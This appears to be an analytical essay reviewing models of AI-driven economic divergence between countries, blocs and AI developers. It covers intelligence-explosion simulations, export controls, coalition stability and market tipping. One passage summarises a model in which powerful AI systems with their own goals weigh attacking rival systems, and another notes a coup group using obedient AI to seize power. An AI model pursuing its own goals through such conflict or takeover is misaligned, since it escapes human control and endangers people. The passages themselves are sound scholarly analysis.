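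The share of draws in which parity is stable can be closely approximated without simulating any rivalry. According to the reinvestment inequality from the previous section, applied to the ranges in the first table, parity is stable in about 53 percent of the draws with a negative λx. That is 20 percent of all draws, close to the share in the 4,000 runs.

Someone who accepts all the other ranges but has a different view of how likely self-reinforcing technology is can therefore reweight the two groups of runs. The table does this, assuming that positive values of λx remain evenly spread up to 0.50.

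| Weight on self-reinforcing technology | Parity stable | Hundredfold gap by year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 5% |
| 10% | 51% | 13% |
| 25% | 42% | 24% |
| 50% | 28% | 42% |
| 62.5% (as sampled) | 21% | 51% |
| 100% | 0% | 78% |

The same simulation can therefore produce a hundredfold gap in one case out of 20 under a sceptic's assumptions, or in three out of four under a believer's. The 4,000 runs don't help to decide whose assumptions are right.

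Climate scientists had a similar argument about how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Several groups started from an even spread of possible values, which they said represented ignorance. Annan and Hargreaves (2018), in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, point out that an even spread from 0 to 20°C is a strong belief, since it puts the chance of more than 6°C of warming at 70 percent before any data are considered. The results depended heavily on the upper limit, which the researchers had chosen without good reason.

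The results also depend on which quantity is spread evenly. Annan and Hargreaves estimate an unknown number from one measurement, first with an even spread over the number and then over its fourth power. The probability that the number exceeds 3 is 2.3 percent the first way and 7.8 percent the second. Sytsma spreads λx evenly, but he could equally have spread the time a technology gap takes to halve or double, and the shares would have been different. Climate researchers had measurements to correct a bad starting assumption, but there are none yet for AGI, so the assumption's effect on the result goes uncorrected.

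Sytsma warns against reading the results as forecasts, but writes in the summary that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions", citing the 40 to 60 percent of runs that reach a hundredfold gap. This argument does not work, because nearly all of those runs have a positive λx, and the two camps disagree about whether a positive λx is exceptional. The online essay *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes that disagreement to a lack of strong evidence. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues in the previous section would put λx below zero for now.

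About 78 percent of the runs with self-reinforcing technology reach a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6 percent of the others. This comparison is more informative than the overall shares because it does not depend on how many draws fall in each group. Within this model, the sign of λx matters far more than the length of the head start or the speed of capital. The comparison would still shift if the largest λx were 0.1 instead of 0.5, or if learning from deployment were much weaker than the range allows.

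In the robustness checks, lowering capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changes the share of runs with a decisive advantage by less than a percentage point, and widening the range for capital depreciation makes no material difference. Sytsma concludes that the patterns are structural features of the feedback system, not artefacts of his calibration. The checks do not settle this, because he varied quantities that have little influence on whether a gap grows and did not change the range for λx.

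### Why the gaps become absurd

A diverging run can produce ratios that no real economy could reach. Suppose a leader starts with a log gap of 0.25, which makes it 28 percent richer, and the log gap grows exponentially at a rate of 0.25 a year, well within the allowed ranges. After ten years the log gap is about 3 and the leader is 21 times richer. The leader becomes 100 times richer during the twelfth year. After 20 years the log gap is 37, a ratio of more than 10¹⁶ to 1. If people in the follower economy earned $10,000 a year, each person in the leading one would earn over a million times the present output of the whole world.

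This happens because the log gap grows exponentially, so the difference in growth rates keeps rising. At the start of the example, the leader outgrows the follower by about 6 percentage points a year. By the time the leader is 100 times ahead, the ratio between them is more than tripling every year, and by year 20 it is growing more than 10,000-fold a year. No supply of chips, energy or raw material could support that growth, but the equations include no limit on it.

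Unlimited growth also explains why the choice of threshold hardly matters. In the example, the ratio goes from 50 to 100 in about eight months. Nearly every run that reaches 50 before year 20 also reaches 100, so moving the threshold adds only a point to the share. Sytsma counts this insensitivity as a sign of robustness, but it comes from the same growth that makes the later ratios meaningless.

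Sytsma's reply, mentioned in the first section, is right that catch-up which strengthens with the gap would keep the gap finite, but its claim that the gap would still be very large does not follow. If the leader in this example also faced the catch-up term from the toy example, with c at 0.047, its growth would initially slow by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. That is too little for anyone to detect, yet the gap would settle at ten to one. A weaker force could leave it at a thousand to one. Sytsma's simulations include no such force, so they cannot show how many of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps would remain if it were added.

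Fixed parameters have a similar effect. A run that draws a strongly positive λx keeps it for two decades, although AI research could run short of ideas, data or chips well before then. If the feedback in the example stopped after five years and catch-up took over, the leader would be about 2.4 times richer at the peak, and the gap would then shrink.

### What the follower can do about it

Sytsma also tests whether a follower can prevent a hundredfold gap by acting late. For each run that produced such a gap, he goes back to the moment when the leader first became five times richer than the follower, changes some of the parameters for the remaining years, and runs the simulation again.

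He calls the first policy full-stack denial. It combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions that stop the leader from turning income into new infrastructure. The medium version cuts both learning from deployment and reinvestment by 20 percent, makes the hardware limit 40 percent stronger, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. The second policy, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards, procurement rules and lists of trusted suppliers to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. In its medium version, learning from deployment falls by 10 percent, the effect of technology on deployment falls by 20 percent, and deployment leads decay faster by 0.02 a year. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

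| Policy begun at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gap averted, with self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap averted, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

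The right-hand column comes from only about 80 runs. Its percentages fit a group of 83, in which medium denial averts 56 hundredfold gaps and medium containment averts 12. With so few runs, chance could move the 67.5 percent for medium denial by about ten points either way. That isn't enough to eliminate the difference between the two columns, but the sample is small for policy advice.

Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion resists intervention once it is under way, because both policies act mostly downstream of the feedback that drives it. The size of the policy matters at least as much. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04 in a group where λx goes up to 0.50, so it can turn the feedback negative only in the 8 percent of that range nearest to zero. The strong version can do so in the nearest 12 percent. These percentages are close to the shares of hundredfold gaps that the two versions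 avert, 6.2 and 11.5 percent. A policy that lowered λx by 0.25 would avert far more, but Sytsma gives no evidence on how far real chip controls would lower it.

A run counts as averting a hundredfold gap if the gap has not appeared by year 20, when the simulation ends. Without self-reinforcing technology, the median run reaches a hundredfold gap after 14.5 years, and where medium denial fails to prevent the gap, it still delays it by almost five years on average. A delay of that length would push many runs past the end of the simulation with the gap still growing. Sytsma writes that denial can return the system to stability, but does not report how often it did. Six in ten of these runs end with a gap below fiftyfold, which could reflect either stability or delay.

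Acting earlier helps most against an intelligence explosion. Strong denial averts about a quarter of the resulting hundredfold gaps if it begins while the lead is still small, but only 11.5 percent if it begins at a fivefold gap. In the other, smaller group, weak and medium denial lose some of their effect when the follower waits, but strong denial works about equally well across the early starting points. Sytsma concludes more generally in the summary that early weak action beats late strong action under both policies and all mechanisms. The smaller group's figures do not fit that conclusion very well, since strong denial there averts over 90 percent of the hundredfold gaps even when it begins at a fivefold gap.

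In these equations, the follower's window to act never closes, because a policy that makes parity stable does so at any gap. A follower who adopted it at fiftyfold would still catch up eventually. But delay leaves the simulated follower less time, which matters because the test has a fixed threshold and a fixed end date. In the earlier example, the lead goes from twofold to fivefold in a little over three years and from fivefold to hundredfold in just over four, so acting at twofold rather than at fivefold nearly doubles the time available. A real follower would have another reason to hurry, because a country with a fifth of its rival's income may no longer be able to enforce anything against it, whereas the simulated follower's power to deny chips doesn't shrink as it gets poorer. A real follower may not have such power at all. The export controls that DeepSeek faced were imposed by the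 United States, which is generally thought to be ahead.

In the model, the leader does not retaliate by cutting off the follower's supplies, and it does not stockpile chips before the controls begin or move its factories to a friendlier country. Third countries appear only indirectly, as markets that containment closes, and they cannot form alliances, pool their research or sell to both sides. The model also has no accidents, because Sytsma assumes that AGI does what its operators intend. A leader that deploys faster than is safe therefore never has to shut its systems down and give the follower time to catch up.

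## Trade, copying and coalitions among countries

Followers have more options in a world of many countries than in Sytsma's two-economy model, where a single diffusion term covers every way of learning from the leader. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought asks whether a leading country could come to produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone. He thinks it probably could, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others copying its technology. In this section, an outcome is balanced if several countries or blocs keep substantial shares of world output.

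### Growth that depends on size

Output has recently doubled about every 30 years, at a roughly constant rate of growth. If two blocs start with 60 and 40 percent of world output and both grow at 3 percent a year, their shares never change. Davidson expects AGI to end this pattern, because a country could then turn output into more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, and that labour would produce more output. He illustrates the result with this equation:

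Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is initial output, t is time and k is a constant. The economy grows at the yearly rate kY, so when its output doubles, its growth rate doubles too. Output becomes infinite at time 1/(kY0), which mathematicians call a blow-up. No real economy could reach that point, so the equation can describe only the years before some limit takes hold.

If the bloc with 60 initially grows at 3 percent a year, the bloc with 40 initially grows at 2 percent. The leader's blow-up comes after 33 years and four months.

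| Fraction of time to leader's blow-up | Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Time for leader's next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 16.7 years |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 8.3 years |
| 0.9 | 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 1.7 years |
| 0.99 | 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 2 months |

The follower nearly triples its output over these 33 years but ends up with 2 percent of the total. More than half of the leader's gain in share comes after year 20, so the outcome depends on how fast an economy can grow before it runs into physical limits. Davidson says output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce most of the world's output. He finds it plausible that, at the limits of technology, AI systems and factories could double within weeks.

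### Trade and supply chains

The equation treats each country as growing alone. Countries that trade freely are closer to a single economy, so Davidson applies the equation to trading blocs. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If it traded with no one and the other three quarters traded among themselves, its share would fall below 5 percent by the time the rest were nine tenths of the way to their blow-up. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

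Davidson thinks the United States could get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, so its share can't rise eightfold. He presumably multiplied the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives a share of 73 percent. Britain is weak evidence for this, because its share must have started at an eighth or less to rise eightfold. A bloc could get there under less optimistic assumptions, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

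Exclusion also slows the leader's growth. If the blocs in the example traded so freely that their combined output of 100 set the growth rate for both, growth would start at 5 percent a year and the blow-up would come after 20 years, with the shares fixed at 60 and 40 percent. The leader would produce 600 in year 18. On its own, it would produce 130 that year and reach 600 in year 30.

Davidson argues that the sacrifice could be small, because a few weeks of slower growth might bring lasting dominance. That is true only if the leader splits off late. In the example, leaving delays the leader's blow-up by two thirds of the time left before the combined economy's blow-up. The delay is more than 13 years at the start, but only 16 months if the combined economy is already doubling every year. A patient leader would trade first and exclude followers later, and followers who expected this would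 build their own supply chains while trade lasted.

Countries' dependence on each other makes suddenly ending trade more damaging. No country can make advanced chips alone, and Davidson imagines the United States having to rediscover everything that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, has learned. He supposes that ending trade might cut every country's output to a third. If all countries lost the same proportion, their shares of total output would not change, and the leader would still outgrow the rest from a lower starting point.

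But there is no reason to expect equal losses. If the leader's output fell by two thirds, from 60 to 20, and the follower's fell by half, from 40 to 20, the lead would be gone. Davidson suggests that the leader could avoid the shock by withdrawing from trade gradually, or could threaten to withdraw to get a trade deal that keeps it ahead. But a supplier with a near-monopoly on an essential machine also has bargaining power, because it can hold out for a large share of the profits or sell to the follower.

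### Copying

Davidson considers technology copying the strongest objection. Copying helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for decades. Even AI technology is difficult to keep secret. When the American developer OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph relating performance to computing time, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar models much easier to build. Rivals can also train on the outputs of any model they can buy access to, and they can take chips and robots apart to copy them.

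To prevent this, a government would have to ban its own firms from making many profitable sales, accepting lower output now for a larger share later. Davidson thinks the most likely candidate is the United States and its allies, which could extend their existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also do it, using obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy.

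The effect of copying depends on its speed relative to growth. Suppose copying raises the follower's yearly growth by 0.14 times the log gap in output, the catch-up rate from the toy example in the first section. When the two economies are nearly equal, the lead shrinks if the leader grows by less than 14 percent a year and widens if the leader grows faster. Starting from 3 percent growth, the 60–40 split narrows to about 51–49 over 26 years before it begins to widen. By the time the leader holds 98 percent of output, its economy has to double more than once a day. But if growth were already 30 percent a year when the 60–40 lead appeared, the same rate of copying would be too slow to close it.

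It is unclear whether copying would speed up along with everything else. Engineers who take a robot apart work at human pace, so if AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, what they learned would be obsolete before they finished. But a follower with good AI could use it for copying too, and AI should help at least as much with reproducing a finished product as with inventing one. Copying is therefore most likely to fail if the follower has no comparable AI during the months or years of fastest growth, so the measured lag between countries' best models matters.

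Davidson gives another reason to expect a lot of copying. AI provides cognitive work, which is most valuable when combined with factories, machines, raw materials and manual labor, and most of these are outside the United States. American firms would compete to sell AI services to, for example, German manufacturers. The AI would tell German workers how to build better robots with German machines, those robots would build the next generation in Germany, and so on. Most physical production would then happen outside the leading country, and it is hard to keep a technology secret from the people using it.

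A country that hosts production may not keep the income from it. Davidson points out that a single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, whereas competition among several might leave most of the gains with the Germans. American firms might also buy up the German factories over time. Germany could then produce a large share of world output while much of the income went to shareholders elsewhere, although the German government could still tax what the factories produced.

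### Space resources and a single firm

If a leading country stopped improving its technology, its lead would normally shrink as other countries copied it. Davidson argues that claiming resources in space could prevent this, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources, its temporary lead in technology would become a permanent lead in resources. Its share would rise above 90 percent only if whoever arrived first could claim more than a proportional share, and Davidson leaves open whether that is possible.

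Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up. If it began with $1 trillion of self-replicating machinery and had nine months, it would have to double that stock every month to exceed everyone else's $400 trillion. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that the company might start from much more capable AI than he had assumed, which makes the scenario more plausible, though he still considers it unlikely.

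### Poorer countries and a fixed delay

Most countries are neither leaders nor close followers. The blog ChatGDP, by a grant-maker who works on growth in poor countries, models what happens to them if AI transforms the leading economies. The author treats an economy as a collection of tasks, each of which goes to a person or a machine:

Y = (K/f)^f · (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

Output Y depends on machines K, human labour L and the share f of tasks that machines do. When machines do 30 percent of the tasks, doubling the number of machines raises output by 23 percent. When they do 90 percent, doubling them raises output by 87 percent, so investment produces much faster growth. In the central case, f rises along an S-shaped curve to full automation over 15 years in the leading economies, and their growth reaches 18 percent a year. Poorer economies follow the same curve ten years later.

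After 25 years, average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. These countries have the full boost to growth by then, but they have missed ten years of it, at about 16 percentage points a year, which accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. Missing five years would leave income at 45 percent of its level without the delay. If rich and poor countries otherwise grew at the same rate, a ten-year loss would increase the ratio between their incomes fivefold. The ratio between incomes in Britain and Mali has also increased fivefold, from about 5 to 1 in 1800 to 25 to 1 today.

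In this model the gap stops widening once both groups grow at 18 percent, so it ends up large but bounded. Davidson's equation also keeps the follower a fixed time behind, since the bloc with 40 reaches 60 after 16 years and eight months and then repeats the leader's path. But growth in his equation never stops accelerating. Whether a fixed delay ends in a lasting gap or in winner-take-all therefore depends on whether growth eventually levels off.

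The delay comes mainly from low wages and expensive machines. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. The author calculates the delay as the time machine costs take to halve, multiplied by the number of halvings a country needs to make up its disadvantage. A tenfold disadvantage takes 3.3 halvings, or ten years if costs halve every three years. The delay would be little more than three years if AI made machine costs halve every year, a more optimistic possibility that the central case leaves out.

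The historical evidence is mixed. The economists Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that newer ones arrive in poor countries sooner, with a delay of about six years for the internet. But the gap in how intensively countries use a technology after it arrives has widened. Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft, objected that many countries never completed earlier transitions such as electrification, so a fixed delay may be too generous to them. The author agrees but kept the fixed delay for simplicity.

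Trade does not change the conclusion of ChatGDP much. The author expects more demand for minerals, energy and tourism, but thinks automated factories in rich countries and China would outcompete producers such as Ethiopian clothing makers. This argument depends on robots becoming nearly as good as people at physical work. If they do not, poorer countries could specialise in that work, and the author concedes that the argument would be much weaker.

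### Which coalitions hold together

A bloc trying to outgrow everyone else has to stay united. Davidson gives the example of 100 people with equal shares of world output, 51 of whom form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee these later splits may prefer not to form the first bloc.

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) study this kind of problem in politics. In their model, a coalition with most of the power can expel everyone else, but its members can't commit to not splitting it again later. A coalition is self-enforcing if no majority within it could expel the rest and then stay together itself. When members have almost equal power and the majority rules, they find that only coalitions with 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on members can rule.

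A coalition of two fails because the slightly stronger member has a majority and expels the other. A coalition of three survives. Any two members could expel the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because it would be expelled next. In a coalition of four, three members can expel the fourth and then stay together. Three members can also expel the rest from a coalition of five or six, since the three strongest of six have slightly more than half the power. A coalition of seven survives because three members are no longer a majority, and a group of four, five or six would fall apart after expelling the others. Each stable size is twice the previous one plus one, so the next three are 15, 31 and 63.

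A coalition of 51 is therefore unstable, because 31 of its members could expel the other 20 and stay together. If those 20 can tell that they would be expelled, they refuse to join, and the remaining 31 are well short of a majority of 100. A coalition of 63 is stable. Foresight prevents the collapse towards a single winner, but it leaves 37 actors outside the coalition.

The result is sensitive to small differences in power. If all 100 actors have exactly equal power, as in Davidson's example, a pair is stable because neither member has a majority, and the stable sizes become 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The coalition of 51 still fails, and a stable coalition of 64 excludes the other 36. Larger differences matter more. By the same reasoning as before, three blocs with 40, 35 and 25 percent of the power would all survive, but a bloc with 55 percent would not need a partner. Acemoglu and colleagues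 make the same exception for a disproportionately powerful player.

Farsighted actors might also join the 51 if they could not tell who would be expelled. Each would have a 31 in 51 chance of ending up with 1/31 of the total, for an average share of 1/51, which is more than the 1/63 each would get in the stable coalition. An actor that cared only about its average share would take the gamble. This fits Davidson's reply that a bloc might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do.

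Growth also takes time, whereas expulsion in the political model is immediate and final. If 26 of the 51 members left early, the other 25 could trade with the 49 excluded countries, and that bloc of 74 would outgrow the 26. The 26 would therefore have to wait until the 51 produced more than 98 percent of world output, which in Davidson's equation happens only after 99.9 percent of the time to the bloc's blow-up has passed. Until then, the option of trading with the excluded countries protects the bloc's weaker members.

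Davidson also replies that three things could hold a bloc together. Its members might share an ideology, such as support for democracy, that no smaller group within it could claim. They might use AI to make promises that nobody could later break. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. He finds shared ideology and government control the most convincing. All three would make exclusion easier, because 51 actors who can trust each other don't need the extra 12 members that make a coalition of 63 stable. Binding commitments would protect balance only if they covered all 100 actors.

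### Force and the number of survivors

Davidson sets military intervention aside, but the growth example suggests that if the follower ever fights, it would do better to do so early. Its share of world output falls from 40 percent at the start to 14 percent by year 30.

Uncertainty about who would win changes which coalitions form. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, model three actors who share the spoils of government in proportion to their power. One actor or a pair can start a conflict, and chance partly decides the winner. They find that two actors may join forces even though both foresee turning on each other after winning, and that two may fight while the third stays out.

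This can be rational. Suppose three equally strong actors each hold a third of the total, and two of them attack the other. If the attackers have an 80 percent chance of winning together, and each then has an even chance against its partner, each can expect 40 percent of the total, which is more than it started with, before subtracting losses from fighting. Under majority rule, the weaker member of a pair can't expect such a gain, because it is certain to lose the later fight with its partner.

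Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply similar reasoning to powerful AI systems with goals of their own. They use the term "polarity problem" for the question of how many such systems will survive. In their model, an attacker weighs its chance of victory against the harm it would suffer if it failed. Suppose victory has a value of 1, peace 0.5 and a failed attack 0. Attacking is then better than peace if the chance of victory is above 50 percent. If retaliation or lost trade lowered the value of failure to −4, the chance would have to exceed 90 percent. Trade therefore also discourages attacks, because an actor that depends on its rivals' goods has more to lose if its attack fails.

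Having more actors also makes it more likely that several survive, because a single winner has to defeat all the others and divide its resources among the attacks. If an actor has a 90 percent chance of beating each of nine rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating them all is only 39 percent. The outcomes would not be independent if the rivals ran similar software with the same security flaw, because one successful method might then defeat them all. Doubt about who is ahead also encourages defence in their model, because an actor that may be behind risks destruction if it prepares an attack instead of protecting itself.

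The model leaves out bargaining. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational actors may fight despite the costs if they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or if they cannot commit to keeping a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions would hold. A follower that made concessions would only weaken itself, and the leader could still attack later. They accept that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word, which would make an outcome with several survivors more likely. But if deals are possible, their recommendation to keep rivals unsure about who is ahead could backfire, because it would be harder for the two sides to agree on what each could win by fighting.

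## When the market for AI models tips to one firm

Countries can stay level with each other while a single firm sells AI to all of them and, as in Davidson's German example, keeps most of the gains. This section calls an outcome balanced if several developers keep substantial shares of AI model users or sales, and winner-take-all if one developer has nearly all the users or sales.

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead at the time. By November 2024, when Korinek and Vipra (2024) updated the argument in *Concentrating Intelligence*, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. *Concentrating Intelligence* describes fierce competition, but still identifies most of the forces from the earlier paper that could end it.

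### Forces that concentrate the market

A developer pays to train a model once, and after that, each new customer costs only the computing needed to answer their requests. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and a finding that such spending on leading models had roughly tripled every year. The average cost per customer falls as a developer gains customers, so a large developer can undercut a small one.

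The number of developers that can survive depends on whether training costs grow faster than revenue. Suppose training a leading model costs $1 billion a year, and customers together pay $10 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. The market can then support ten equal developers. If the training cost triples every year and the $10 billion only doubles, the market can support two developers after three years and one after four. If both triple, it can still support all ten. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether training costs or revenue will grow faster.

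Learning from users pushes the market towards one firm less strongly than it did for social networks. One person's use of ChatGPT does little to directly benefit another, although developers can train on the data users generate. Korinek and Vipra think this data matters but is not the main source of better models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that such learning can favour the trailing firm if each extra batch of data adds much less than the one before.

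Sharing inputs across products also favours large firms. One model can copyedit, check code and plan holidays, so a developer that has paid to train it can enter another line of business cheaply. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of chips and strong colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay a premium to hire them away.

Control of inputs such as chips and cloud computing can determine which firm dominates before customers choose between models. By one estimate in early 2024, Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while building competing models of its own, which gave it a way to put pressure on OpenAI. Large firms can also absorb rivals without buying them. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

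The last force is the self-reinforcing progress that dominated Sytsma's simulations. Korinek and Vipra write that it may let the leading developer keep pulling ahead, as long as progress does not become harder too quickly. They expect a large monopoly in the extreme case, where a developer's model can improve itself without human help. If this force is strong, the market can tip to one firm even if the other forces are weak.

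### Natural monopoly and the threat of entry

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than two or more could. It is contestable if newcomers can enter easily enough to make even a lone incumbent keep its prices down and its quality up. A market can be both, so high training costs alone do not mean that customers will suffer.

Korinek and Vipra's best evidence that the market is contestable is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023. Within 17 months, one of its models placed it among the top three developers on a leaderboard where users compare answers. This shows that entry was possible for someone with a great deal of money, though xAI also had a close relationship with the social network X. But an entrant that fails cannot recover what it spent on training. A firm that expects the incumbent to respond with a price war may therefore stay out, and is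 more likely to do so as training gets more expensive.

Low prices are also weak evidence that competition will last. In late 2024, the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until they have nothing left to pay for fixed costs. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms went through years of such losses before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

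Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the last remaining firm could charge. If a customer values the firm's model at $30 a month and a free one at $22, and both cost the same to run, the firm can charge at most $8 above running costs. Someone still has to pay to train the free model. Meta paid for its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising and had started too late to compete at the frontier. Anyone who simulates a market with a good open-weight rival is therefore also assuming that a sponsor has some other reason to pay for it.

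### Customers who arrive one by one

One of two equally good products can take over the market by chance. Arthur (1983) shows this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* with a model in which customers arrive in random order, choose one product and keep it. Each customer weighs personal taste against an advantage that grows with the number of a product's earlier users.

Suppose two AI models, A and B, compete for customers. Half the customers are programmers, who value A at $10 a month more than B, and half are lawyers, who value B at $10 a month more. Each user who joins a model makes it worth 50 cents a month more to everyone who arrives later. When A is 20 users ahead, its extra users are worth $10 a month to a lawyer, which cancels the lawyer's preference for B. If undecided customers join the model with more users, every customer from then on picks A.

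| A's lead in users | Value of the lead to a new customer | A lawyer's choice | Chance that A takes the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | B | 50% |
| 5 | $2.50 | B | 62.5% |
| 10 | $5 | B | 75% |
| 15 | $7.50 | B | 87.5% |
| 20 | $10 | A | 100% |

Until one side is 20 customers ahead, each new customer raises or lowers the lead by one at random, as in a series of coin tosses. A run of programmers early on can decide the winner. On average, it takes 400 customers for one side to get 20 ahead. If A does so after exactly 400, it has 210 users and B has 190. A competition authority would see a market split 52.5 to 47.5, although every later customer will choose A. After 4,000 customers, A has 95 percent of the market.

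A firm can take the market even when customers on average prefer its competitor's product. If lawyers valued B at $15 more than A instead of $10 more, customers on average would prefer B. A would then need a lead of 30 to win over the lawyers, while B would still need a lead of only 20 to win over the programmers. A would nevertheless take the market in 40 percent of runs.

Arthur assumes that nobody owns the technologies, so nobody can cut prices to catch up, whereas AI developers can. When A is ten users ahead, a $5 discount on B makes the contest even again, unless A's owner matches it. The winner may then be the firm that can afford losses for longest, so the outcome would depend less on luck and more on access to capital.

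The assumption that each user adds the same amount matters more. By the time A has 95 percent of 4,000 customers, its lead would be worth $1,810 a month to each new one, which is absurd when tastes differ by only $10. Arthur notes that two technologies can share the market if the gains from use level off. In the example, if users can add no more than $8 a month to a model's value, no lawyer ever abandons B, and each model ends up with about half the customers. In cotton spinning, two kinds of machine shared the market until the 1920s because manufacturers' needs varied. One machine was more efficient, but the other could handle a wider range of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different grades.

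### Sharing data and making it easier to switch

Korinek and Vipra discuss requiring developers to share data, which would give a rival part of the benefit from each new user. In the example, if each firm gets half the improvement that the other's users produce, a one-user lead is worth 25 cents instead of 50, and lawyers don't choose A until it is 40 users ahead. The table shows the results for a market of 10,000 customers.

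| Share of the improvement that the rival also gets | Lead at which customers abandon their preferred model | Average number of customers before that happens | Chance that it happens within 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 400 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 40 | 1,600 | Almost 100% |
| 75% | 80 | 6,400 | 81% |
| 90% | 200 | 40,000 | 9% |
| 100% | Never | Never | 0% |

Sharing half the benefit only delays tipping, while sharing nine tenths usually prevents it in a market of this size. The delay grows with the square of the lead required for tipping, so most of it comes from the last steps towards full sharing. Korinek and Vipra point out that mandatory sharing also clashes with privacy rules that restrict the transfer of data between firms, a problem the model does not include.

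Unlike the customers in Arthur's model, real customers can also switch firms later. Suppose A has 95 percent of the market, but learning has levelled off and its larger user base is worth only $3 a month. A lawyer using A would gain $7 a month by moving to B. If moving costs the equivalent of $12 a month in rewritten software and lost chat history, no lawyer moves. If a common interface and portable histories cut that cost to $4, all the lawyers move, and the market returns to an even split.

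Easy switching can help one firm take the market. If A's user base were worth $16 a month, B's remaining lawyers would gain $6 by leaving. They would stay if moving cost $12 but leave if it cost $4. Lower switching costs therefore restore a shared market only when differences in taste outweigh the advantage of size. A simulation that assumes interoperability needs to get that comparison right for its result to be of much use.

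Buyers who insist on two suppliers help keep the market balanced in either case. If half of all customers buy both models, their purchases don't change the lead, so the market takes twice as long to tip. Even after it tips, B sells to half of all customers and keeps a third of all subscriptions. Korinek and Vipra note that flat monthly fees discourage people from paying for several models, and suggest services that offer access to many models for one fee.

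### How imitation affects the incentive to innovate

Easier copying keeps rivals close, but it also shortens the time a developer profits from being ahead. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models this trade-off with two firms in each industry. A firm that is behind has to catch up before it can take the lead. It can catch up through its own research or by imitation, which succeeds at a rate h per year.

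The simplest version allows a lead of only one step, so the leader does no research. A firm that is level with its rival chooses its yearly rate of success, x, according to

x²/2 + (r + h)x = Γ/β

Here r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, Γ is the extra profit from taking the lead, and β measures the cost of research. As h rises, x falls, because the leader expects to be copied sooner. But a higher h also brings firms level more often, and when they are level, both try to push the technology forward.

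As an illustration, let a leader earn 1 a year, level firms 0.25 each and a follower nothing, with r at 0.05 and β at 5. The model then gives these results:

| Average time to copy the leader without research | Success rate of a level firm, per year | Share of time the firms are level | New advances per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying impossible | 0.50 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 2 years | 0.23 | 57% | 2.6 |
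| 1 year | 0.13 | 80% | 2.1 |
| 6 months | 0.07 | 93% | 1.3 |

When copying takes two years, the firms are level more than half the time and progress is faster than with no copying. When it takes six months, they are almost always level, but each has so little to gain from a lead that progress is slower than with no copying. Aghion and colleagues find the same pattern in most versions of the full model, where leads can grow to any size: as copying gets easier, progress first speeds up and then slows down.

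The effect of open research or open weights on progress depends on how fiercely developers compete once they are level. If level firms competed so hard on price that they made no profit, as Bertrand competition implies, pulling ahead would be worth more, but catching up would be worth less. New advances would then fall slightly to 1.9 a decade without copying, but rise to 2.8 with copying that takes two years.

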